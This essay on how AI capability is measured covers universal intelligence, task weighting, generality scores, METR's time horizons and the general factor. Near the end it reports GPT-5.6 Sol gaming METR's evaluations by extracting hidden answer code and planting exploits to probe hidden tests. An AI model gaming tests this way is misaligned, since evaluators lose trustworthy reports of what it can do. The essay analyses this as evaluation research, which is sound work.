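An evaluator can reply that real problems are a tiny and unusual part of all possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this reply precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them all. But among strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. A uniform average over all problems is therefore almost entirely over problems without a pattern, where no method can learn anything.

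Real data look very different from random data. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on ordinary datasets and used them to compress the correct answers. This worked for most of the tables they tried and for two standard image collections, whereas random answers would almost never compress. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into image format and trained networks built for vision on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove upper limits on the networks' error. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random parameters.

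These experiments help explain how a single learner can succeed at many of the problems people care about, but they offer little help in choosing weights. The datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems, because people collected them, usually in the hope of finding a pattern. An evaluator can learn from Goldblum and colleagues that patternless tasks deserve almost no weight. But programming and translation both have plenty of structure, so this doesn't help the evaluator decide whether w should be 0.2 or 0.6.

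### Weighting by simplicity

The boldest attempt at a neutral weighting uses simplicity itself as the weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, and μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward, and no environment may give more than 1 in total. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and that respects the limit on rewards.

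Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description about a millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score under this formula because it is useless in almost every environment except chess, which is fairly complex and so has little weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

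They needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one. They point out that the no-free-lunch theorems therefore don't apply, since those assume a uniform distribution. They also chose to weight by simplicity because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which they take to mean preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests reward the same habit. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next.

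So the weights rest on a view of how an intelligent agent reasons. Legg and Hutter say that a high score would be meaningful whether or not anyone regarded it as a measure of intelligence, and their formula places no limits on how an agent works inside. But the weights are still not neutral, because someone who doubts that intelligent agents should favour simple hypotheses has no reason to give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this position. It supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula.

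### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter hoped to measure intelligence without relying on the preferences of any culture or species. They observed that people who design ordinary intelligence tests balance logic, language and visual puzzles according to their own culture, values and theories. Computation seemed to offer a more fundamental basis. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as an idea that takes one word in one language may need a sentence in another. To define K, somebody has to pick a reference machine, the universal computer for which the programs are written.

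Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But a translator of only twenty bits allows the weight of an environment to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

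Eight years later Hutter and Jan Leike proved that there is no general guarantee of this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, a class that includes all the computable ones. They scale the discounted rewards so that every score lies between 0 and 1. A universal weighting gives each of these environments some positive weight, with a total of at most one, and a change of reference machine amounts to a change of weighting. A policy is a complete rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. For every number ε above zero, however small, they prove the following:

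- Given any universal weighting, there is a second one whose optimal policy scores less than ε above the lowest possible score under the first.
- Given any policy that is optimal under one universal weighting, there is another weighting under which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- Given any computable policy, there is a universal weighting under which it scores less than ε below the highest possible score.

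The proof of the second result uses an environment that gives no reward forever after the supposedly optimal policy's first action, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. This environment gets a weight of 1 − ε, and the remaining ε is shared among all environments in the old proportions. The supposedly optimal policy now scores at most ε, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. By the third result, there is a weighting under which an agent that does nothing is almost as intelligent as an agent can be.

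The theorems establish that such weightings exist, but they don't show that two reference machines an engineer would find natural ever disagree this badly. Leike and Hutter call the machines in some of their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural universal machines by how easily each one can simulate the others. This required a stable distribution over machines, and none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

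Requiring short translators offers limited protection against rigging. One of the rigged machines in the paper makes an agent follow an arbitrary computable policy through the threat of zero reward forever if it deviates. The agent complies as long as the policy's expected reward stays above ε. With ε at 0.001, this machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

### Comparison without weights

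An evaluator can also avoid weights and ask only whether one policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and a policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it. Leike and Hutter show that this criterion ranks no policy above another if the evaluator considers all environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal in any set of environments that contains the class described above.

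The proof shows that no policy dominates another. If policy P does better than policy R in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment can reproduce this history and then give the maximum reward forever if the agent acts as R does, and no reward otherwise. R does better than P in that environment, so P does not dominate R. These environments are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. *Bad Universal Priors* covers policies that always choose the same action after the same history, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to policies that choose at random.

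On a short list of tasks, dominance is more useful. Add a system C that scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three tasks from the opening example. A and B both dominate C, so both beat it whatever positive weights w we choose. But neither A nor B dominates the other. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each of which beat the other on some tests.

Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If each comparison between two systems were an independent coin toss, the probability that one system would dominate the other would be one in four on three tasks and one in 512 on ten. Dominance is more common than that in practice, because real systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Still, a company whose model loses on every task can escape being dominated by finding one new task on which its model wins, and the evaluator then has to decide whether that task belongs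 on the list.

A useful compromise between reporting a total and reporting only dominance is to publish the weights at which the ranking changes. A statement such as "A leads unless the third task carries more than 37.5% of the weight" holds whatever weights a reader prefers, and each reader can apply it to her own. With ten tasks the boundary is harder to describe, but readers can still calculate the ranking under their own weights if the evaluator publishes the separate scores.

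### Weights from wages

People who want a total can take the weights from outside the test. Wages are an obvious candidate because they come from a market instead of a psychological theory. OpenAI took this approach in 2025 with GDPval, a test of paid work. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and selected 44 occupations within them that pay large amounts in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. These include lawyers, software developers and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compared each model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

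This design uses wages to select occupations but not to weight them. OpenAI's 220 public tasks include five for each occupation, so a plain average gives an occupation with a small payroll as much influence as one with a large payroll. Making the weights reflect the economy too would require multiplying each occupation's result by its share of wages.

Even then, the weights would reflect a view about what matters. Weighting by wages leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, and GDPval also leaves out paid work done mainly by hand. Wages also change over time. Suppose the three tasks in the example correspond to jobs with payrolls of $40 billion, $30 billion and $30 billion. The third task has 30% of the weight, and A leads. If its payroll rises to $45 billion while the others stay the same, its share becomes 39% and B takes the lead, though neither system has changed.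 Automation could instead reduce a job's weight just as machines learn to do it cheaply, if its payroll collapses as a result.

Wages are still a reasonable choice of weight for someone who wants to know how much paid work AI could take over, but a poor one for someone who wants to know whether a model would help a parent at home. These two people could hold identical views about intelligence and still want different information.

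### Weights from use

Weights can also come from the people who will use the system. A translation agency might give the third task 60% of the weight, which puts B ahead by 0.72 to 0.54. A software firm might give it 10%, which puts A ahead by 0.84 to 0.62. Artificial Analysis follows this principle in its indexes for single professions.

A capability score can have a modest kind of justification, relative to a stated mixture of tasks. Wolpert's analysis of search supports this approach. Researchers have put thousands of person-years into the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and Wolpert presumes that their algorithms now fit the kinds of map that interest them. The algorithms are good relative to that distribution of maps, even though nobody has written it down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly argue that a learning method that takes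 an explicit assumption about the problem as an input, alongside the data, needs justification only relative to that assumption. Many standard methods work this way.

In practice, it is hard to find out what users need. A firm can count the requests its staff make in a month, but people soon stop asking for things that a system does badly, so the log understates the need for them. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. An anaesthetist seldom sees a severe allergic reaction, but a hospital should not weight that task by how often it comes up. The hospital also has to judge how much harm a failure would do, which a log of past requests doesn't show.

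### Is a suite of tasks just another task?

Some critics think a problem arises before anyone chooses weights. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. They compare it with a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not singly or in pairs, so the ability belongs to the whole circuit. When an agent's context changes, its performance will generally change too.

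Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence is tied to context, specific to tasks and impossible to compare on a single scale. If they are right, a suite of a hundred tasks is itself one large, particular task, with its own tools, instructions and marking rules. A high score shows that an agent does well at that suite in that setting, and adding another hundred tasks only makes the suite a larger particular task.

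Much of this is correct, and it matters for AI evaluation. A language model that can run code is a different combination from the same model without that ability, so evaluators should report which one they tested. But the circuit also shows how comparison is still possible. An engineer can put two batteries in turn into the same torch and see which gives more light. The result might be different in another torch, but it is a fact about the batteries in this one. An evaluator who runs two models on the same suite, with the same tools and limits, makes the same kind of comparison. She can agree that the suite is one big task and still report which model did better, but she can't treat the result as independent of the setting.

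Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a related argument in 2021 against benchmarks that researchers treat as tests of general ability, such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. They argued that these benchmarks are limited and somewhat arbitrary selections, and that no finite dataset can stand for general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms sort their contents into eccentric categories, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They said researchers should instead use benchmarks for specific, stated purposes.

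This is a strong argument against calling any list complete, but a much weaker one against an evaluator who says which tasks she used, why she chose them and what she left out. GDPval's list of occupations is incomplete, but readers can see which occupations it covers.

### Small shifts and interested parties

Two papers from 2026 apply the point to claims about artificial general intelligence. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no notion of AGI is independent of a distribution of tasks. He defines generality as expected performance over such a distribution, much as Dhar and colleagues do, but adds an explicit budget for computation, memory, training examples, time and tools. He maintains that without these details, the claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined rather than false. He also considers the reply that a general system could solve every problem.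 Some well-posed problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, so the claim must be restricted to a class of problems, and its meaning then depends entirely on which class is chosen.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI. Suppose that a system must succeed on 95% of tasks, by weight, and succeeds on exactly 95%. Moving a thousandth of the weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails disqualifies it, but its score falls only from 95% to 94.9%. In general, moving a share d of the weight changes an average of scores between 0 and 1 by at most d. A system well above the threshold will therefore still pass after very small shifts of this kind, and an evaluator who reports the average instead of a yes or no avoids much of the fragility.

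Large shifts are more of a problem, particularly when the person making the claim also chooses the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems already count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against six approaches to defining AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the approach based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, one based on economic value was inconclusive because evidence about machines replacing workers was lacking, and the last does not give yes-or-no answers. The author selected and scored the definitions alone, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it. Still, anyone making a claim about "many cognitive tasks" can choose both the tasks and the people used for comparison.

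The paper recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise the criteria. An author with a stake in the result can still produce a fair test. OpenAI sells models and designed GDPval, yet the first results it published ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, above its own. But the makers of A and B could each find a weighting that puts their own system first and describe it as reasonable. If they have to publish the weights before seeing the scores, they lose most of that freedom. The weights will still reflect somebody's priorities, but not a wish to reach a particular result.

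### What matters and what intelligence is

The choice of weights depends on what people need from a system, which they can settle without settling what intelligence is. Two people in a hospital's purchasing department could agree on every weight because both know which mistakes harm patients, even if one is a realist about intelligence and the other thinks it is a myth. Two realists with the same theory could rightly choose opposite weights if one worked for a translation agency and the other for a software firm.

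An evaluator needs a theory of intelligence if she wants to weight tasks by how much intelligence they require, or to reward a style of reasoning, as Legg and Hutter did. Otherwise, she is judging whose work matters and how much. Critics can dispute that judgment without a theory of intelligence, by pointing to the people and kinds of work she has neglected.

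## How can breadth be told apart from high scores?

An average can mislead even people who agree on the tasks and the weights. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary agents that attempt six tasks of four items each. Both get 62.5% of the items right. The first gets two or three items right in every task, while the second gets almost everything right in four tasks and nothing in the other two. The first agent looks more general only if one ignores which items it missed. It fails every item from one domain, including the easy ones, whereas the second agent does well on easy items and fails on hard ones.

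Every real system fails somewhere, so the researchers require a general system to succeed at everything only up to some level of difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives an earlier version of the idea, using the example of a pocket calculator. People consider it general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits, but they wouldn't consider it general if it could multiply only even numbers.

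### Capability and spread

The method starts with a difficulty scale, which assigns each task a number h. The evaluator then plots the system's average success at each difficulty, ψ(h), which ranges from 0 to 1, against h. This plot is called the agent characteristic curve, and two numbers summarize it.

Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A system that always succeeds up to difficulty 3 and always fails beyond it has a capability of 3. Unlike an average over all tasks, the area doesn't depend on how many tasks the evaluator has at each level. Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of 12 levels, and a system solves every task at the lowest three levels and no others. Its average is 25%. If the evaluator adds 120 tasks from those three levels, the average rises to 62.5%, but the capability stays the same. Within a level, ψ(h) is still an average, so the evaluator has to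 decide how to weight the tasks there.

Spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean drop. It uses the curve's first moment, in which successes count for more the harder they are:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing beyond, this is 1.5, or half its capability. If another system has the same capability but misses some easy tasks and solves some harder ones instead, its average is more than half. Twice the average minus the capability is therefore zero for a clean drop and positive otherwise. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues multiply this difference by Ψ and take the square root, which gives

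S = √(2M − Ψ²)

in the same units as difficulty. The generality score is the reciprocal, 1/S, and they treat it as infinite when the spread is zero.

If the curve never rises, each kind of task can be thought of as having a breaking point, the difficulty at which the system starts to fail. Capability is then the average breaking point, and spread is the standard deviation of the breaking points. A system is perfectly general if all its breaking points are the same.

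In a hypothetical comparison of three systems, a novice succeeds at everything up to difficulty 3, an expert succeeds at everything up to difficulty 12, and a patchy system succeeds half the time at every level from 0 to 6. Each fails at anything above its range.

| System | Capability Ψ | First moment M | Spread √(2M − Ψ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3 | 4.5 | √(9 − 9) = 0 |
| Expert | 12 | 72 | √(144 − 144) = 0 |
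| Patchy | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 18 = 9 | √(18 − 9) = 3 |

The novice is as capable as the patchy system, but only the novice's user can know in advance which tasks will go well. The novice is also perfectly general, like the expert, though the expert can do much more. The researchers wanted to allow for a system that is general but not very capable. They point out that people are used to the idea of a very capable specialist but seldom consider its opposite, an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else.

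The generality score is easy to misread without the system's capability next to it, because a machine that fails at everything also has a spread of zero. The score describes only the tasks in the suite, so if every task is a multiplication, an ordinary calculator gets a perfect score. It measures how regularly a system succeeds, and it indicates breadth only if the evaluator has included many kinds of task at each level of difficulty.

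The formulas use only one system's results and the difficulty scale, so an evaluator can score a single chimpanzee or program. Once the scale is fixed, the result doesn't depend on who else takes the test. A general factor can't measure one system's breadth because it summarizes how the members of a group differ from one another, and a group with a strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists.

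### The error in the 2025 formula

Dhar and colleagues adopt this score, but the formula they print for the spread is a different one:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is M/Ψ, the average difficulty of the successes. The formula measures how widely the successes are scattered around that average. For the three systems it works out as follows:

- Novice: h̄ is 1.5, the integral from 0 to 3 is 2.25, and S is 1.5.
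- Expert: h̄ is 6, the integral from 0 to 12 is 144, and S is 12.
- Patchy: h̄ is 3, half the integral from 0 to 6 is 9, and S is 3.

The generality scores are the reciprocals, about 0.67, 0.08 and 0.33. The system that fails half the time at every level scores four times as high as the expert, which never fails up to difficulty 12. The original measure doesn't have this fault, since it gives the expert a spread of 0 and the patchy system a spread of 3.

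The printed formula goes wrong because a system that masters harder tasks succeeds across a wider range of difficulties, so the expert loses generality with every additional level it masters. The formula also doesn't account for where on the scale the successes lie. A specialist that solves everything between difficulty 9 and 12 but nothing easier gets a spread of 1.5, the same as the novice, whereas the original formula gives it √(63 − 9), or about 7.3. Dividing the integral by the capability, to make it a proper variance, doesn't solve the problem, because the patchy system still comes out as more general than the expert. The spreads become 0.87 for the novice, 1.73 for the patchy system and 3.46 for the expert.

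In their text, Dhar and colleagues describe a small spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. The 2021 formula fits that description, so they could correct the mistake by printing that formula instead. Until they do, anyone who compares models with the published formula will penalize a model for solving harder tasks.

### Mazes, letters and smells

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested their measure on people, animals and machines. To compare tests with different difficulty scales, they also used a normalized score that runs from −1 to 1. A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it gets 1, a system that succeeds equally often at every difficulty gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1.

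In one study, 496 people each attempted 23 mazes, in which they had to find a route through a lattice that collected as many dots as possible. Previous research had linked difficulty to the size of the maze, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The average normalized generality was 0.31, but 66 people (about 13%) scored below zero, which means that they failed more on easy mazes than on hard ones. The researchers suggest that some of these people used a strategy that worked only for certain mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

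The researchers also looked for a general factor in the same results. No factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so none was dominant, yet some individuals scored as very general. These findings are compatible. If all 496 people had solved every maze up to difficulty 15 and none beyond it, each would have been perfectly general, and there would have been no differences between them for a factor to explain.

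The maze study is better evidence that the two analyses can give different results than it is about any particular participant, because 23 mazes are not many to draw a curve from. Someone who misses a single maze at random has a 1 in 23 chance of missing the hardest one, which would make them look perfectly general.

Another study gave 48 people and 12 computer programs letter series in which they had to find a missing letter or the next one. It measured difficulty with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for a program's running time. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They could solve difficult series that followed such a progression but missed easy series that followed some other pattern, a weakness that an average score would have hidden.

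The study also included programs that gave the same letter every time. Most had low generality, but the one that always answered "a" had higher generality because "a" happened to be the right answer to a few easy problems. On a short test, a few lucky answers can make a system look more regular than it is.

Capability and generality are worth reporting separately because they don't always rise together. The correlation between capability and normalized generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the people who did the letter series. It was 0.92 in a study where people, macaques and neural networks recognized distorted images, though the researchers suspect that the experiment's design, with its narrow range of difficulties, produced much of the correlation. People and macaques got more than 60% of the least distorted images right in every case, while none of the six networks did so consistently.

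The hardest results to interpret came from ten rats that had to tell a new smell from smells they had met before. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of earlier smells, which went up to 71. Most of the rats did almost as well with many smells as with few, and their generality scores were low. Under the usual theory of the task, a rat's memory has a limit, so it should have succeeded up to a certain number of smells and failed beyond it.

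The rats' scores could mean that rats have patchy memories, or that the number of smells has little to do with what makes the task hard for them. If the second is true, another scale, such as how similar the smells are, might show a clean drop. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this, and treat the average generality of a group as an indication of how much of its behaviour the difficulty scale explains. A low generality score can therefore mean either that the animal is a specialist or that the scale is flawed.

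### Choosing a difficulty scale

The most direct evidence that the scale matters comes from a study of 419 classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The classifiers had to assign 150 iris flowers to three species using the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals. The study applied two measures of difficulty to the same results. One counts how many of the ten flowers most similar to a given flower belong to a different species. The other builds a decision tree, a series of questions about the measurements, and counts how many it takes to classify the flower.

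With the measure based on similar flowers, the most general classifier was a decision tree combined with a statistical method called naive Bayes, and the most capable was a neural network. With the measure based on questions, a support vector machine was the most general and a linear discriminant the most capable. Both top places changed even though the classifiers' answers were the same. The two new leaders had similar spreads, 0.368 and 0.379, so this study doesn't reliably show which classifier is the most regular. But it does show that an evaluator can't call a system the most general without saying which measure was used.

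Which of two systems counts as more general can depend on the difficulty scale, even when the scales put all tasks in the same order. Suppose difficulty is the time a task takes a person. One system always succeeds on tasks of up to 1 minute, succeeds half the time on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and never succeeds on longer ones. A second system always succeeds on tasks of up to 60 minutes, succeeds half the time on tasks of 60 to 120 minutes, and never succeeds on longer ones. For curves of this shape, the spread is half the width of the range where the system succeeds half the time. In minutes, the spreads are 1.5 and 30, so the first system is far more general. If the evaluator counts in doublings of time instead, the ranges are two doublings and one doubling wide, so the spreads are 1 and 0.5 and the second system is more general.

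To avoid this ambiguity, evaluators need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale for AI capability, and that claims about the size of an improvement are therefore much less secure than they look. The generality score needs an interval scale for task difficulty. The area under the curve gives every unit of difficulty the same weight, so choosing a scale also sets the weights.

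A scale can come from the properties of the tasks, such as the size of a maze or the number of things to remember. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this intrinsic difficulty. It lets an evaluator score one system without testing any others. But it requires a theory of what makes tasks hard, and the rats show how such a theory can fail. An intrinsic scale is also harder to find for a suite that mixes contract law with web design than for mazes, because legal and design tasks share no obvious property that an evaluator could count.

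Difficulty can also come from other systems' results, with tasks that few systems solve counting as hard. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo did this with item-response theory in their 2018 paper, for computer programs that play video games. In its two-parameter form, the model gives the probability that a system solves a task as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates able systems from less able ones. Since nobody knows θ or b at the start, the software guesses the abilities, uses them to estimate the difficulties, uses the difficulties to improve the abilities, and repeats.

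This works for any kind of task, but it again makes the result depend on the population of systems tested. Suppose eight of ten systems solve one task and three of them solve another, so the first task is easier. A developer then enters 30 near-copies of a model that fails the first task and solves the second. Now 8 of 40 systems solve the first and 33 of 40 solve the second, which reverses the order of difficulty and the shape of every other system's curve. Human populations rarely change so abruptly, but anyone can copy a program. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the difficulties once, using a stated group of systems, and applying them to every newcomer. The result then depends on the original group but not on later entrants.

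### Human working time as difficulty

The best-known difficulty scale in current AI evaluation is the time a task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it to calculate what it calls a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a smooth curve to the agent's success rate. The curve has the form

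p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the time at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and β is how steeply success falls around that point. H is the 50% time horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the point where the curve crosses 80%. Neither figure is the time the agent itself spends, since agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

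The curve is an agent characteristic curve with time on a scale of doublings. The 50% horizon indicates how far the agent gets, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons indicates how regular it is. If an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is 1 and the spread is about 2.6 doublings. If another agent has the same 50% horizon but its 80% horizon is half of that, β is 2 and the spread is 1.3 doublings. The second agent is more regular, but the 50% horizons alone don't show this.

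But the fitted curve still doesn't show some kinds of patchiness. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its success rate near 50% at this length came largely from differences between tasks, and much less from luck on each attempt. The patchy system in the earlier example could likewise fail half of all tasks every time or fail each task half the time. The curve would be the same, but trying again would help the user only if the system fails each task half the time.

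Evaluators can measure how long people take on almost any task without a theory of what makes it hard. Using that time to rate difficulty assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. The GPT-5 results show this is true only on average, since tasks of similar length ranged from trivial to impossible for the model. The times also depend on who does the task. METR's professionals work on unfamiliar projects, so someone who already knows a project would probably need less time than the scale indicates.

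The tasks also limit what the result shows. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A time horizon from this suite therefore measures how far a model gets in technical work, not how many kinds of work it can do.

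By 2026 the suite was also becoming too easy. METR (2026) added tasks in January, but in May it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours. With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

### What counts as a success

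A more basic problem appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested using the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

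METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model, the tasks and the human times are the same in every row. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

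Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, since an agent that steals an answer might have been able to find it honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes rewards a real skill, but not the one the task was designed to test. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

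The choice of how to count cheating, like the choice of weights, depends on what the result is for, not on a theory of intelligence. A firm that wants to know whether it can trust a model with unsupervised work should count cheating as failure, because it can't use work produced that way. Someone worried about what a model could do to a badly secured computer system has reason to look at the exploits too. But both have to decide what counts as doing the task before they can draw a curve, and for Sol this decision mattered more than anything else in the calculation. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating depends partly on the test.

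METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives newer results and includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they are best taken as approximate. A 40-hour working week also falls between the lowest and highest estimates for Astra's predecessor, Sol, so nobody can tell how much Astra improved unless both models are measured on the same tasks with the same rule for cheating.

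The new suite also has tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scored tasks favour clear-cut work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons for real research. In earlier work, METR similarly found that agents' performance drops substantially when scoring is holistic instead of automatic.

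Including such work makes a suite broader, but it also makes success harder to define. Two evaluators who run the same tests on a program will get the same result, but whether a new evaluation is useful depends on who is judging it and what they need it for. If METR's staff had accepted designs that needed a day of repairs, some of the models' failures might have counted as successes, and the curve would have moved without any change in the models.

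## Do correlated scores show that intelligence is one thing?

Researchers compare test scores across many people or systems because the scores of just one can't show whether they have a single cause. If one quantity drives performance on every test, those with more of it should tend to do better on all of them, so the scores should be correlated.

When people take a varied set of mental tests, their scores on almost all of them correlate positively with one another. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises.) Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman's evidence for it in 1904 included schoolchildren's marks in different subjects. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that researchers have since found it across many sets of tests, populations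 and cultures. Psychologists still disagree about what produces it.

### From a table of correlations to a general factor

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and gets these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
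| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The numbers are all positive, but they also follow a stricter pattern. Vocabulary's correlation with puzzles is 1.125 times arithmetic's, and its correlation with memory is 1.125 times arithmetic's too. Spearman's theory explains this with the simplest reflective model, λθ + e, with θ as one mental quantity instead of temperature and λ as each test's response to it. If all the scores and θ have the same spread, the correlation between tests i and j is

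rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Psychologists call the λ's loadings. In this table they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The psychologist can calculate the loadings from the correlations. For example, the square of vocabulary's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81.

The theory could have failed here, because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. They can do so only if the products 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 are equal, and all three equal 0.3024. Real tables never fit exactly, so researchers use a program to find the loadings that fit best, and they may add more factors if one leaves too much unexplained. They often decide how many to keep by parallel analysis, which retains a factor only if it is larger than the factors that random data of the same size would produce.

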